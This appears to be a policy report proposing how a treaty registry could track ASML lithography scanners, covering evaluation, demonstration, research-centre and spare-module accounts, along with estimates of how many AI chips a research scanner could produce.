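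ASML also lets some customers use a scanner for a free or evaluation period before they buy it. These arrangements mainly help customers start using new high-end models, and ASML expects them to buy the machines at the end. ASML accounts for the arrangements in one of two ways. Under an operating lease, the scanner remains ASML's property, and if the customer returns it, ASML either gives it to its own development engineers or reworks it for sale. Under a finance lease, ASML records the sale at the start, along with a receivable for the money it expects from the customer. Two identical scanners in the same fab could therefore appear in ASML's accounts differently, one as equipment and the other as a receivable. A registry that follows custody would list both in the fab's account, with the date each evaluation ends.

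ASML also takes back used scanners. It doesn't promise to repurchase the systems it sells, but it sometimes does so when another customer wants one. According to ASML's web page *Refurbished systems*, the company has been buying back and refurbishing its PAS 5500 scanners, a model from 1991, since 1997. It now does the same with early machines from the newer TWINSCAN line. The same page states that almost every lithography system ASML has sold is still in use at a customer's fab. If that is even roughly right, a DUV registry would have to track machines through several owners over thirty years or more.

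A single scanner could start as a prototype, spend two years in ASML's laboratory, go to a chipmaker for evaluation, come back, and end up with a different buyer in another country. Each step is legitimate and would take one paired entry. Errors are most likely when engineers rework the scanner between steps. They may replace several modules and change the configuration, and the sales department may give the machine a new model name, so that it no longer resembles the scanner that entered the workshop. If the vendor closed the old entry and opened a new one, the registry would show one scanner retired and another built, and inspectors would lose the machine's history even though the totals were right.

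### What money values can show

ASML publishes the value of these asset groups each year, and an outsider might hope to work out how many scanners they contain.

| On ASML's books, € million | End of 2024 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Finance receivables (mainly systems on free use or evaluation) | 399.8 | 626.8 |
| Part of those receivables due within a year | 82.6 | 613.5 |
| Inventories: raw materials | 4,911.2 | 5,298.5 |
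| Inventories: work in process | 4,872.3 | 4,768.5 |
| Inventories: finished products | 2,019.5 | 2,135.1 |
| Machinery and equipment, after depreciation | 2,409.6 | 2,715.4 |

Finance receivables grew because ASML shipped more systems for free use or evaluation than customers bought at the end of such periods. Nearly all the receivables were due within a year, so most of these evaluations would probably end during 2026, and a registrar would have expected a cluster of status changes. Inventories grew partly because ASML bought back more systems.

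ASML's net transfers between inventories and property understate how much equipment moved in each direction. In 2025, transfers added a net €328.0 million to the original cost of ASML's property. They also removed €109.1 million of accumulated depreciation, which could only have built up on equipment that ASML had already been using. Equipment that had cost at least €109.1 million must therefore have returned to inventories, and equipment that had cost at least €437.1 million (328.0 + 109.1) must have moved into property. In 2024, the net transfer was €40.0 million out of property, but the same reasoning gives at least €136.4 million out and €96.4 million in.

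These amounts cannot be converted into a number of machines, because prices vary widely by type. In 2025 the average High NA scanner sold for about €289 million, other EUV scanners for €237 million, immersion DUV scanners for €79 million and the simplest type, which uses an older mercury-lamp wavelength, for less than €6 million. The finance receivables could represent two High NA scanners or eight immersion scanners. ASML's sales of used systems, €575.7 million in 2025, could represent two EUV machines or about a hundred of the simplest ones. Inventories are even harder to convert, because ASML values them at cost and they include parts and measuring equipment.

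Depreciation makes the problem worse. ASML writes off machinery over one to seven years. If a prototype cost €100 million and the company wrote it off evenly over five years, its book value would be €20 million after four years and zero after five, though it might still print as well as when it was new. A registry has to count it as one scanner throughout.

Asset values can sometimes rule out the presence of a scanner. At the end of 2025, ASML's long-term assets in China, including buildings and equipment, were worth €89.3 million. This is less than half the average price of an EUV scanner, so ASML could hardly have had a new one among its own equipment there. The figure is weak evidence against the presence of other scanners, since it excludes inventories and customers' machines, and an old scanner might have no book value left.

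A registrar would learn far more from the records behind these totals. A company that moves a machine from inventories to property must know which machine it moved and when. The treaty could require the vendor to include the frame number in the record of each transfer and send a copy to the registry. A vendor would then have to falsify its financial books as well as its registry entries to conceal a change of use, and its auditors might notice. But auditors look for errors large enough to mislead investors, and an error involving one fully depreciated scanner might be too small.

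### Training and demonstration rooms

ASML's published accounts don't separate training or demonstration machines from other equipment. An address wouldn't be enough to identify them either. In 2025 the company fitted out cleanrooms and warehouses in leased buildings in the Netherlands, the United States and China, but a cleanroom could contain a complete scanner, part of one for engineers to practise on, or no lithography equipment.

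A training system may be a complete machine or only part of one. An engineer learning to replace a wafer stage needs only the stage, its mountings and enough of the frame to make access as difficult as it is on a real machine, while one learning why a scanner prints one layer slightly out of line with another needs a machine that can expose wafers. A vendor might own both kinds, and might use a complete scanner for training only until a customer wanted it.

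Demonstration machines are more likely to be complete, because a chipmaker considering a purchase will usually want to see what the scanner prints. Exposing one layer is only a small part of making a chip, and making chips with a demonstration scanner far from any fab would be very slow because the wafers would have to travel back and forth between layers. A demonstration scanner next to a fab could quietly add production capacity.

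A registry should therefore ignore the name of the room and record which main modules are mounted on each machine and whether it can expose a wafer. If it can't, the vendor should declare what is missing and how long its engineers would need to fix that. A frame and optics without a light source would be a registered scanner under the rule proposed above. A practice stand with a single wafer stage would belong in a module account.

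For machines that can expose wafers, the registrar also needs some measure of use, and could use the number of light pulses the source produces. ASML already offers a maintenance service for light sources under which it bills customers monthly by pulse count. A hypothetical source that fires 6,000 times a second produces about 43 million pulses in two hours and 518 million in a full day. If the vendor has declared two hours of lessons a day and the counter shows ten times as many pulses as those lessons would produce, the machine is being used for more than teaching.

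The comparison would make heavy use hard to disguise as occasional use, but it would not catch everything, because engineers also fire a source to test it without a wafer in place, and a vendor could exaggerate its teaching hours. The vendor would also need to report any replacement of the source or its counter, since a new counter would start from zero.

### The scanner that SMIC ordered

A buyer can also order a scanner and never receive it. DutchNews' *Chip machinery maker ASML wins first order from China* (May 2018) relays a newspaper report that SMIC had ordered an EUV scanner for $120 million. ASML doesn't name its customers. Clarke's *ASML delays Chinese delivery of EUV lithography tool* dates the order to April 2019, with delivery due by the end of that year. The later date may be a mistake, or SMIC may have revised its order or placed a second one.

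ASML needed a Dutch licence to export the machine, and its existing licence expired in June 2019, according to *ASML looks to future as focus falls on China-US tension* (2020). The company applied for another, and a spokeswoman said in the South China Morning Post's *Dutch chip maker ASML denies reports delayed China order is due to* that it could not ship EUV machines to China while the application was pending. SMIC described the delivery as still at the "paperwork" stage. ASML was still waiting in March 2021, the newspaper reported in *US-China tech war*, and it never received the licence.

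It is much less clear what happened to the scanner. ASML's plans at the time cast doubt on Tom's Hardware's unsourced statement that it "remains in the Netherlands". Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, said in January 2020 that if the company couldn't ship to one country it would ship to another, and that the delay would not affect its finances. ASML had sold 26 EUV scanners in 2019 and expected to ship 35 in 2020. With that much demand, it is unlikely to have left a machine worth more than €100 million idle for six years. Most likely ASML either sold SMIC's scanner to another customer or never built one specifically for SMIC, and "remains in the Netherlands" is a loose way of saying that the order was never filled. If ASML did sell it, it is probably already counted among the 314 operating scanners.

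A registry could settle the matter by listing machines rather than orders, so that an order alone would create no entry. Chipmakers commit money to scanners well before delivery. In 2025, ASML sold financiers €3.5 billion of claims to down payments on systems that it would ship in 2026 or later, and many of those scanners may not have existed yet. A scanner would enter the vendor's factory account once technicians had mounted its optics on a frame, regardless of the intended buyer. If the vendor then gave it to a different customer, only the note about the intended buyer would change.

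A finished scanner without an export licence should have its own status, with a date on which the vendor must explain its plans for the machine. The status matters most when the buyer has already paid. The buyer may have a legal claim to the scanner and the vendor may want the space, so both may have a reason to move it. The registrar should know about the claim before anyone arranges to ship the scanner.

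### A dated duty to return

A scanner sent abroad for a demonstration has the opposite problem, because it leaves without a buyer and may find one while away. US export law lets exporters send many controlled goods abroad temporarily without applying for a licence if they meet the conditions in *§ 740.9 Temporary imports, exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) (TMP)*, a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS).

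For a demonstration, the exporter must keep ownership of the goods, and the exporter, its employee or its designated sales representative must keep "effective control" of them. Nobody may use the goods more than an effective demonstration requires. Showing them at one site for more than 120 days after installation and debugging requires permission. The goods may stay in a warehouse before or after the demonstration as long as the exporter controls what happens to them. The export papers must name the exporter as the final recipient, in care of whoever will look after the goods.

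The exception doesn't apply if the exporter already has an order for the item, knows that it will stay abroad longer than the exception allows, or intends to lease it out there. Otherwise, the item must return as soon as practicable and within a year of export. An exporter that wants more time must apply at least 90 days before the year ends, and can get at most four years from the original export. An exporter that wants to sell the item abroad needs the same kind of licence as for sending it directly to the buyer.

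ASML's Dutch-built scanners mainly need Dutch licences, so this is a model for a registry, not a description of how the scanners are shipped. It also would not allow anyone to demonstrate an advanced scanner in China. For the lithography equipment it lists, BIS's *Part 740* rules out every licence exception except one for government use if the destination is Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

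The rule is useful mainly because it prevents indefinite loans. The exporter breaks the law unless the item is back or has a licence to stay by the last day of the year. A registry could record the due date in the entry for the scanner's departure. If no matching receipt, extension or approved sale had arrived by then, the software would flag the scanner, even if nobody suspected the vendor.

The time limits would need changing for scanners. If an EUV machine takes six months to install and the demonstration lasts the full 120 days, a one-year limit leaves about two months to dismantle the machine and bring it home. Vendors would routinely apply for extensions, and officials stop reading applications they routinely grant. Eighteen months might be more realistic for EUV and a year for DUV. Both limits should run from dispatch, as the American one-year limit does, because a vendor can easily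 prolong "installation and debugging".

The registry should also be stricter about control and require the vendor to have an employee on site or a seal on the machine, because a designated sales representative may be a local company with its own interest in the sale. ASML's evaluation systems would need a separate rule, since the American exception excludes leases and a chipmaker evaluating a scanner is supposed to run it as it likes. For these systems, the customer should be the custodian, and the due date should be the end of the evaluation period. The vendor could help enforce that date by supplying the scanner's software under a licence that expires the same day. ASML already sells some software for fixed periods.

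### Statuses and warning signs

The table below lists proposed statuses for a vendor's scanners. It omits the ASML-imec laboratory in Veldhoven because that belongs with the research centres. A scanner that the vendor dismantles for parts would move to the module accounts.

| Status | Custodian | How the scanner normally leaves it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under assembly | Vendor | First light, then testing | Far longer in assembly than others of the same model |
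| In factory testing | Vendor | Customer's signature, or dispatch without the full test | Repeated tests with no named customer |
| Sold and held | Vendor | Dispatch to the owner, or a cancelled sale | No delivery date, or an export licence that has expired |
| Installing | Chipmaker | Signed site acceptance test | Wafers for sale before anyone has signed |
| Prototype in research use | Vendor | Rework and sale, or dismantling | A transfer to inventories in the financial books with no matching registry entry |
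| Demonstration | Vendor | Return, or an approved sale | A missed return date, or use beyond the declared demonstrations |
| Evaluation | Chipmaker | Purchase or return | The period has ended and neither has happened |
| Training | Vendor | Rework and sale, or dismantling | A missing module appears, or the pulse count exceeds the teaching hours |
| Bought back | Vendor | Refurbishment and resale, or dismantling | A refurbished scanner leaves under a new number |

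## Accounting for scanners at research centres

The ASML-imec laboratory in Veldhoven is hard to record in a vendor's accounts because two organisations run it and outside companies bring their work to it. A single company usually owns and operates a scanner at a production fab and is its only user, whereas the owner, operator and users of a scanner at a research centre may be different organisations from several countries. The host state may be the only government able to admit an inspector.

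### Who holds research scanners

The Veldhoven laboratory opened in June 2024 with the first prototype High NA scanner, an EXE:5000. According to ASML (2024), chipmakers could use it to develop "private" processes while they waited for their own machines, and suppliers of materials and equipment could use it too. ASML probably owns the scanner, since Tom's Hardware's *ASML teams up with Imec for sub-2nm process technologies* places the first High NA machines at ASML's own sites. imec's chief executive called the laboratory a "virtual extension" of the organisation's cleanroom in Leuven, but a registry couldn't treat it as part of that cleanroom, because Veldhoven is in the Netherlands and Leuven is in Belgium.

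imec now has a High NA scanner of its own. It announced the arrival of an EXE:5200 in Leuven on 18 March 2026 and expected to have it fully qualified, meaning proven ready for regular work, by the fourth quarter, according to *Imec receives the world’s most advanced High NA EUV system* (2026). imec does not appear to have announced this by early December, though the quarter still had some weeks to run. It planned to keep the Veldhoven laboratory open in the meantime. A registrar would want to know what happens to the prototype after that, since ASML could keep it, dismantle it or rework it for sale.

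Sterling reported for Reuters that imec was buying the Leuven machine, which costs about $400 million, to give companies and researchers shared access. The scanner is the centrepiece of NanoIC, a €2.5 billion pilot line with €1.4 billion of public funding. imec says start-ups and universities can use the line as well as large companies. imec is therefore both owner and operator. However, the public funders may have attached conditions to the machine's use or resale, and the registrar should ask for any that exist.

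New York's governor opened a High NA centre in Albany on 30 November 2026, just after engineers had run the first wafers through an EXE:5200B there. The governor's office expected qualification within days, according to *Albany chip research center opens after its first wafer runs* (2026). NY Creates, which runs the site, describes the centre as publicly owned, and its partners include IBM, Micron, Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron. The site already offered companies access to standard EUV. In July 2025, Natcast, which was set up to run a federal chip research programme, began operating an "EUV Accelerator" there for its own researchers and the programme's members. If a programme like that lost its funding, the users would change even though the machines stayed in place.

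The development scanners that are easiest to identify in Korea and Japan belong to chipmakers. ASML sent its first pre-production EUV scanner, an NXE:3100, to a Samsung research facility in South Korea in 2010, according to ASML's *Making EUV*. South Korea's SK hynix became the first memory maker to install a commercial High NA system in late 2025, according to Cutress (2026) in *Intel Starts Shipping High-NA EUV Silicon*. The Japanese company Rapidus installed an EUV scanner in Hokkaido in December 2024 for a pilot line, on the site where it plans to mass-produce chips.

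| Scanner | Owner | Operator | Host state | Main users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXE:5000 prototype, Veldhoven | Probably ASML | ASML and imec | Netherlands | Chipmakers, suppliers, imec |
| EXE:5200, Leuven | imec | imec | Belgium | Partner companies, start-ups, universities |
| EXE:5200B, Albany | A New York public body | NY Creates | United States | Partner companies, researchers |
| High NA systems, Oregon | Intel | Intel | United States | Intel |
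| High NA system, SK hynix | SK hynix | SK hynix | South Korea | SK hynix |
| EUV scanner, Hokkaido | Rapidus or a public funder | Rapidus | Japan | Rapidus |

The registry would need one custodian for each scanner. In Veldhoven that should be ASML, if it controls the building. The entry for Leuven should name the building and the specific imec legal entity, because imec has separate entities in Belgium, the Netherlands, the United States, Taiwan, India and China.

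An ASML executive said in September 2026 that ten High NA systems were running at four customers and that three more were being shipped or installed, according to IT之家's *ASML：High NA EUV累计曝光超135万片晶圆，10台客户系统投运* (2026). The machines for imec and Albany may well be two of those three. If so, chipmakers had nearly all the rest and were using them largely for development. A registry that counted only scanners held by research institutions as research scanners would miss most of the research.

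### The alpha demo tools of 2006

imec and Albany also received the first two full-field EUV machines, meaning machines that could print an area the size of a large chip in one exposure. ASML (2006) called them "alpha demo tools" and announced in August that it had shipped both. They started with a low-power xenon light source, according to Montgomery (2006), in *ASML takes first EUV preproduction tool order*. Slides by Stoeldraijer, Ockwell and Wagner (2009), in *EUVL into production*, put the throughput of an alpha tool at about 5 wafers an hour, against 60 for the NXE:3100 that was to follow.

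The alpha demo tools were still useful. Researchers at Albany used theirs to make the first full-field EUV test chips in 2008. Hermans, Baudemprez and colleagues (2009) concluded in *Stability and imaging of the ASML EUV alpha demo tool* that imec could develop processes on its machine until the pre-production model arrived. imec then installed an NXE:3100, which was soon about 20 times as fast as the demo tool.

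There is little public information about what happened to the demo tool after that. imec's short history of EUV, published in April 2026, covers the tool's arrival in 2006 and industrial production in 2019, but not what became of the machine. Both alpha tools may be among the 26 EUV systems that ASML lists as retired, or ASML may have left prototypes out of that list. Neither tool could print an advanced AI chip today, but an engineer trying to build an EUV scanner could learn a lot from the mirrors and stages. A registry should require a closing entry for every research scanner, with the date, the company that dismantled it and the destination of each large module.

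### How many AI chips one research scanner could make

The case for treating research scanners leniently is that there are few of them and they are there to run experiments. But a research scanner may be the same model as the ones in production, so it is worth working out what it could print if somebody ran it flat out:

good chips per year = exposures per year ÷ exposures per wafer × good chips per wafer

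ASML's NXE:3800E, a standard EUV scanner, can expose 230 wafers an hour. IT之家 reports that the High NA fleet is fit to run 84 percent of the time. Standard scanners are a more mature product, so their availability should be at least as high. At 84 percent availability, an NXE:3800E could make 230 × 8,760 × 0.84 = 1.69 million exposures a year.

Each exposure prints one layer on one wafer. Outside estimates for 3-nanometre processes at TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, run from about 19 to 25 EUV exposures per wafer. At 20 exposures per wafer, the scanner could handle about 84,600 wafers a year. The largest chip a standard EUV scanner can print in one exposure measures 26 by 33 millimetres, and about 60 such chips fit on a wafer. If half of them work, that makes about 2.5 million working chips a year, enough for 25 computing clusters of 100,000 chips each.

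A High NA scanner would make fewer. The EXE:5200B has reached 135 wafers an hour, which gives 993,000 exposures a year and, on the same assumptions, about 1.5 million chips. Its optics also halve the area that it can print at once, so, as Cutress explains, a full-size chip needs two exposures that meet in the middle. If each half required its own pass through the scanner, output would drop to about 750,000. (In practice a chipmaker would use High NA for a few difficult layers and print the rest on cheaper machines.)

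All these figures are upper limits, and a research centre would fall far below them because the scanner is only one machine in a long sequence. To match the pace of an NXE:3800E, the rest of the line would have to finish about 1,600 wafers a week, which takes rows of machines for etching, deposition and inspection. A research line may have one or two of each kind. imec's cleanrooms cover over 12,000 square metres, according to *imec opens NanoIC pilot line to drive innovation in sub-2 nm SoC* (2026), but many projects share them.

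Suppose a research line can finish 20 complete wafers a week. It would make 1,040 wafers a year, which would yield about 31,000 good chips. Filling one cluster of 100,000 chips would take more than three years at that rate, or about eight months at 100 wafers a week. The chips would also need memory and packaging from elsewhere. The scanner would be idle most of the time, and a research centre alone could probably make AI chips in the tens of thousands a year but not in the millions.

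This protection disappears if the research scanner can be used alongside the rest of a fab's equipment. A state with good DUV factories and no EUV of its own might need EUV for only the four hardest layers. One NXE:3800E could make four exposures on each of 423,000 wafers a year. The wafers would have to travel between the research centre and the factory several times, which is slow, risks contamination and is fairly easy for an inspector to spot. At a chipmaker's development site, the rest of the fab may be in the same building, so the wafers would not need to leave it.

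Actual use has been much lighter than the ceilings. ASML's executive said that all High NA machines together had processed over 1.35 million wafers by September 2026. If the ten customer systems had each been running for a year on average, that would be about 135,000 exposures per machine per year, or 14 percent of the ceiling. ASML (2026) reported a week later that Intel alone had processed more than a million, so the other owners can't have used theirs much.

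### Lighter rules, equal rules or a cap

Under the simplest regime for research centres, the host state would declare each scanner once a year and inspectors would check that it is there. This would be cheap and research centres would like it, but nobody would monitor what the scanners print, even though one scanner can print layers for 84,600 wafers a year.

Full parity would put research scanners under the same rules as production ones, including any national limit and monitoring of output. Belgium would then need a production allowance to host a machine that serves companies from many countries. A small separate ceiling, like the one on test launchers in START, would solve that problem, but it would limit only the number of machines, not how heavily each is used.

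A third possibility is to cap the number of exposures and read the total from the machine's own log, but a cap low enough to limit chip production would be too low for ordinary research. Suppose negotiators want to hold a research centre to 10,000 large AI chips a year. At 30 good chips per wafer, that is about 333 wafers, or 6,700 exposures, which an NXE:3800E could make in 29 hours. Researchers would use up the year's allowance in a couple of days of ordinary tests.

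No single cap on exposures would leave room for research and also prevent substantial chip production. A cap of 135,000, the rough average for High NA machines so far, would not restrict researchers. At 20 exposures per wafer, it would also allow 6,750 complete wafers, or about 200,000 chips, if the line could finish them. If the process needed only four EUV exposures per wafer, the same cap would allow a million chips.

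A cap on exposures counts them all alike, though most research exposures never lead to a chip. An engineer testing a new coating may expose a wafer once, measure the lines and throw it away. A better design would have two limits, a generous one on exposures and a strict one on finished wafers, meaning those with all the layers of a working processor. Inspectors could count finished wafers as they leave the line for packaging and compare the count with the scanner's log. The exposure limit would still be useful, because a sudden doubling of a scanner's exposures would need an explanation even if no finished wafers had appeared.

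Development scanners inside a chipmaker's fab should be subject to the production rules from the start. The argument for leniency is that research centres have no factory, which doesn't apply to scanners already in one.

### What the Chemical Weapons Convention allows

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, had to solve a similar problem. It bans chemical weapons, but laboratories need small amounts of nerve agent and other warfare chemicals to test gas masks and antidotes. Part VI of its Verification Annex sets limits for the most dangerous group, the Schedule 1 chemicals:

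| Place | Limit | Closest equivalent for scanners |
|---|---|---|
| The whole country | 1 tonne at any time, and 1 tonne acquired in a year | A national limit on finished research wafers |
| One "single small-scale facility" | No reaction vessel over 100 litres, and 500 litres in total for vessels over 5 litres | One designated centre with a full-field scanner |
| One other facility for protective work | 10 kilograms a year | A second centre with a lower limit |
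| Other research, medical or pharmaceutical facilities | 10 kilograms a year each | Shared university or company laboratories |
| Laboratories making under 100 grams a year for research, medicine or pharmaceuticals | No duty to declare and no inspections | Tools that can print only test patterns |

The state must declare its single small-scale facility in detail, and international inspectors visit it and can install monitoring instruments. In exchange, the state can do its most sensitive work there. Research centres with full-field scanners could have a similar bargain, in which their research is recognised as outside the production limits but they accept closer monitoring than most laboratories are used to.

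The national total is also worth copying, because with limits only on each facility, a state could get ten allowances by opening ten laboratories. But a rule of one main centre per country would suit Belgium much better than the United States, which has a public centre in Albany and Intel's development site in Oregon. A shared national limit on finished wafers would allow for both US sites.

The limit on vessels is harder to apply to scanners. It restricts the equipment itself, so a facility that decided to cheat would still have only small vessels. The equivalent for a scanner would be a weak light source. If a treaty held research scanners to the alpha tools' 5 wafers an hour, each could still make 36,800 exposures a year, enough for about 55,000 chips. The limit would also prevent researchers from studying how a process behaves at production speed, which is one of the main reasons companies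 come to a centre like imec.

The two cases also differ in speed. A laboratory needs time and precursor chemicals to make a tonne of nerve agent, and the convention's yearly declarations suit that pace. A scanner can print 333 wafers' worth of EUV layers in little more than a day, although the rest of the line would take months to finish the wafers. A yearly report of exposures would come far too late, so the log would have to reach the registrar daily, or at least trigger an alert when a count passed its limit.

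### Tools that print only test patterns

Some EUV tools, such as small-field exposure tools, can't make chips. They project a pattern onto a tiny patch of wafer so that researchers can test coatings and masks without paying for a full scanner. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California has one called the MET5, which has a numerical aperture of 0.5 and a field of 0.2 by 0.03 millimetres.

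Each exposure covers 0.006 square millimetres and a full-size chip covers 858, so the tool would need 143,000 exposures for one layer of one chip. At one exposure a second, with no time allowed for moving or aligning the wafer, that would take about 40 hours. A chip with 20 such layers would take more than a month, and the patches would almost certainly not line up well enough for the circuit to work.

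An exemption from the limits is clearly right for these tools, as it is for laboratories making under 100 grams of a Schedule 1 chemical. An exemption from the register is more doubtful. Small-field optics are much smaller than those of a production scanner, but the people who design, polish and align them learn skills that a secret scanner project would need. Registering each tool with its field size and location would add almost no burden. The treaty should define the category by field size rather than by name, because engineers could in principle fit an "experimental" tool with larger optics. A limit of one square millimetre would be ample for test tools.

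### Confidential work and changing hardware

Companies that develop "private" processes in a shared laboratory will not want an inspector to read a scanner's log. The log can record which mask is loaded, the dose of light and the position of every field, and a rival could learn a lot from that. Even a plain count could reveal that a company was close to launching a product.

The registry doesn't need most of the data in a research scanner's log. The operator's software could replace each mask's name with a code that stayed the same every time the mask was used, and remove the doses and positions before sending the data. The registrar would then see that one unnamed mask had printed 600 wafers, but not whose mask it was or what was on it. Monthly totals would be enough for ordinary reporting, with an immediate alert only above a limit. Inspectors would need some way to check that the software's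 reports were accurate, perhaps by comparing them with a few days of the full log on the operator's premises.

Hardware changes are probably a bigger nuisance. In a fleet with 84 percent availability, each machine is out of action for an average of 58 days a year, and research machines may do worse because engineers take them apart on purpose. ASML's argument that it would notice when a scanner stopped communicating is weaker at research centres, where this normally happens.

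A registry could handle this with a status called "open for modification". The operator would enter the date, the modules being removed, the counter readings and the expected finish date. Any large module that left the machine for more than a few days would move to a module account. If the work ran far past the expected finish date, the registrar would ask to see the frame. Research centres would complain about the forms, with some justification, but their engineers already keep such records because they can't interpret an experiment without knowing which hardware was on the machine.

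### When research turns into production

Intel has already taken High NA from research into production without relocating a scanner. Intel and ASML finished integrating the first commercial High NA system at Intel's research and development site in Hillsboro, Oregon, in 2024. In July 2026, ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) announced that Intel was using High NA on certain layers of some Panther Lake laptop processors, which were already shipping to customers. Intel confirmed to Cutress that these processors were for laptops on sale and were not just test chips.

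This was proper, since such a site exists to develop processes for production. A registry would still count it as a change of status, but the date would be hard to establish. Intel qualified the layers on both High NA and standard EUV scanners, so it could move the work between them at any time without changing the product. ASML did not say which of Intel's High NA machines printed the layers. Its count of a million wafers at Intel combines early testing, research and production, and an outsider can't separate them.

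The day a scanner prints its first wafer for a customer would be a good date to change its status. Since nobody may know when a wafer is exposed whether it will be sold, the change could be made retroactively. If any chip from a wafer is sold or used in a data centre, the scanner would count as a production machine from the day it first exposed that wafer. An operator that expected to sell chips could change the status in advance to avoid a retroactive change.

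An operator that wanted to hide production would do neither, so the registrar would also have to look for signs of it:

| Record | Usual in research | Possible sign of production |
|---|---|---|
| Masks | Many masks, each used on a few wafers | One set of masks used on hundreds of wafers |
| Dose and focus | Deliberate variation across a wafer | The same settings on every field |
| Return visits | Most wafers pass through once or twice | Most wafers come back for every EUV layer |
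| Working hours | Long gaps for hardware changes | Steady use, day and night |
| After the last layer | Engineers measure the wafers and keep or scrap them | Wafers leave for packaging |

Every sign except the last has an innocent explanation. Before a company can qualify a process, it has to run hundreds of identical wafers to measure how many chips work. This takes months, during which a legitimate development line looks just like a small factory. The registrar should ask the operator for an end date and a destination for the wafers, and then check the destination. A few hundred scrapped wafers would fit in a cupboard, so the operator can keep them in a sealed store until an inspector has counted them.

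## Accounting for spare modules and returned parts

A large module that spends more than a few days outside its scanner would move to a module account, whether it came from a research centre or a production fab. Most modules in these accounts would be spares for working fabs, and many would be in better condition than anything a research centre had taken apart.

### Why scanners need spares

A standard EUV scanner loses up to 5,520 exposures each day it stands idle, so technicians replace a broken module with one from a pool of spares and send the broken one away for repair. The repaired module then joins the pool and may end up in a different scanner on another continent.

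In an EUV scanner, the parts of the light source wear out fastest. A droplet generator shoots tiny drops of molten tin into a vacuum vessel, where a laser vaporises 50,000 of them a second, according to the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. The hot tin gives off EUV light, and a large curved mirror called the collector gathers it. The generator's nozzle can clog, and tin settles on the collector and dims it, so technicians routinely replace both. The projection optics are well away from the tin and may last as long as the scanner.

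These differences greatly affect the size of each pool. Suppose a fleet has 300 EUV scanners, each needs a new collector once a year, and an old collector takes three months to travel, be cleaned and come back. About 75 collectors will be in the repair loop at any time. If one scanner in a hundred needs new projection optics each year and the repair takes a full year, only 3 sets of optics will be in the loop. The intervals are invented to illustrate a real contrast between the two modules. A registrar could know all 3 sets of optics individually but could easily overlook a missing collector among 75.

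The pools are spread over many places. ASML has more than 60 locations in Europe, Asia and the United States, and some of its leased warehouses are in China. It makes sense to keep the parts that wear out fastest near the fabs that use them. Repairs are probably more concentrated, because some need the original maker's equipment. Carl Zeiss SMT makes the optics in Germany, and ASML's subsidiary Cymer, which makes light sources, is in California. A module that fails in Taiwan could cross two or three borders before anyone opens it, and every warehouse and repair centre on its route would need an account.

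### What the 90 percent reuse rate measures

ASML reports that in 2025 it reused 90 percent of the parts returned from the field and from its factories. This figure does not measure how closely the company tracks old parts, though it may well track them closely.

Suppose technicians replace 1,000 parts, 700 of the old ones come back, and ASML reuses 630. The reuse rate is 630 ÷ 700, or 90 percent, which excludes the 300 parts that never came back. A registrar would also need the share of replaced parts that return, here 70 percent.

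A reuse rate also depends on whether it is measured by number of parts or by value. If a company reuses 99 brackets and scraps one set of projection optics, its rate is 99 percent by number and close to zero by value. A part that the company doesn't reuse may still exist at a recycler, at a supplier or on a shelf, and a scrapped module may contain several good mirrors.

ASML's figure is meant to show progress in cutting waste. The registry would need the same records to show what happened to each important module.

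### Which modules deserve a serial number

Individual accounts for every component of the 314 operating EUV scanners would need over 31 million entries, so the treaty needs a short list. A part should have its own account only if it meets all three of these tests:

- Few companies make it.
- Its maker designed it specially for a scanner, so it has hardly any other use.
- A capable outsider would need years to copy it.

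A general-purpose vacuum pump fails the second test because laboratories and factories of all kinds use them. A cable harness may pass the second but fails the third. Projection optics pass all three easily. The results for an EUV scanner might look like this:

| Module | How often technicians replace it | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Main frame | Almost never | The scanner's permanent identity |
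| Projection optics | Rarely | A number for the module and one for each mirror |
| Illuminator, which shapes the light before it reaches the mask | Rarely | A number for the module and one for each mirror |
| Wafer stages and mask stage | Occasionally | A number for each stage |
| Drive laser and source vessel | Occasionally | A number for each |
| Collector | Routinely | A number, with entries made automatically from service records |
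| Droplet generator | Routinely | The same as for the collector |
| Pumps, cables, ordinary electronics | Varies | No account |

ASML's scanners have two wafer stages, so that one wafer can be measured while another is exposed. With one of each other module, each scanner has ten numbered modules. The 314 operating machines therefore contain 3,140, which a small office could manage along with the spares.

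The droplet generator is the most doubtful entry. It is a consumable, and a team that can already make EUV light doesn't need one from ASML. But fabs use so many that a few could disappear unnoticed. Registering them would also add little cost, since ASML's service records presumably identify them already.

DUV scanners would need a shorter list, probably the projection lens and the stages. The registry could start with immersion scanners, which print through a thin layer of water and are the most capable DUV type. Chiu (2026), in *Washington’s Overlooked Leverage Over China’s Chip Ambitions*, puts the number of DUV machines that China relies on for advanced chipmaking at 343, so listing their parts would be manageable. Older DUV machines are much more numerous, and numbering their parts would be a poor use of inspectors' time.

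Someone could move a removable serial number plate to another module, so the maker should engrave the number on a part that nobody can remove without ruining the module, and also store it in the module's electronics. A mirror can also be identified by the tiny errors in its surface, because the maker measures each surface extremely precisely and no two will have exactly the same errors.

The projection optics of a standard EUV scanner contain six mirrors. A repair shop could replace them one at a time until all six were new, with the old six on a shelf and the housing's number unchanged. Replacing a scanner's modules creates the same problem. The registry should therefore give a mirror its own entry when it leaves its housing, and keep the entry until someone installs the mirror in another housing or destroys it.

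### How many scanners a pool could build

A list of modules doesn't show directly how dangerous a pool is. Thirty droplet generators are no use without optics. The buildable-kit count, K, is the number of complete scanners that someone could assemble from the modules in a pool:

K = the smallest value, over all module types j, of floor(sⱼ ÷ nⱼ)

Here sⱼ is the number of modules of type j in the pool, nⱼ is the number that one scanner needs, and "floor" means rounding down to a whole number. The module type that would run out first limits how many complete scanners the pool could supply.

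Suppose an imaginary vendor's pool contains the following:

| Module | In the pool (s) | Needed per scanner (n) | Complete sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main frame | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Projection optics | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Illuminator | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Wafer stage | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Mask stage | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Source vessel | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Drive laser | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Collector | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Droplet generator | 30 | 1 | 30 |

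The pool contains 71 modules, but K is 1 because there is only one set of projection optics. If that set goes into a customer's scanner, K drops to 0, and buying more collectors would not raise it.

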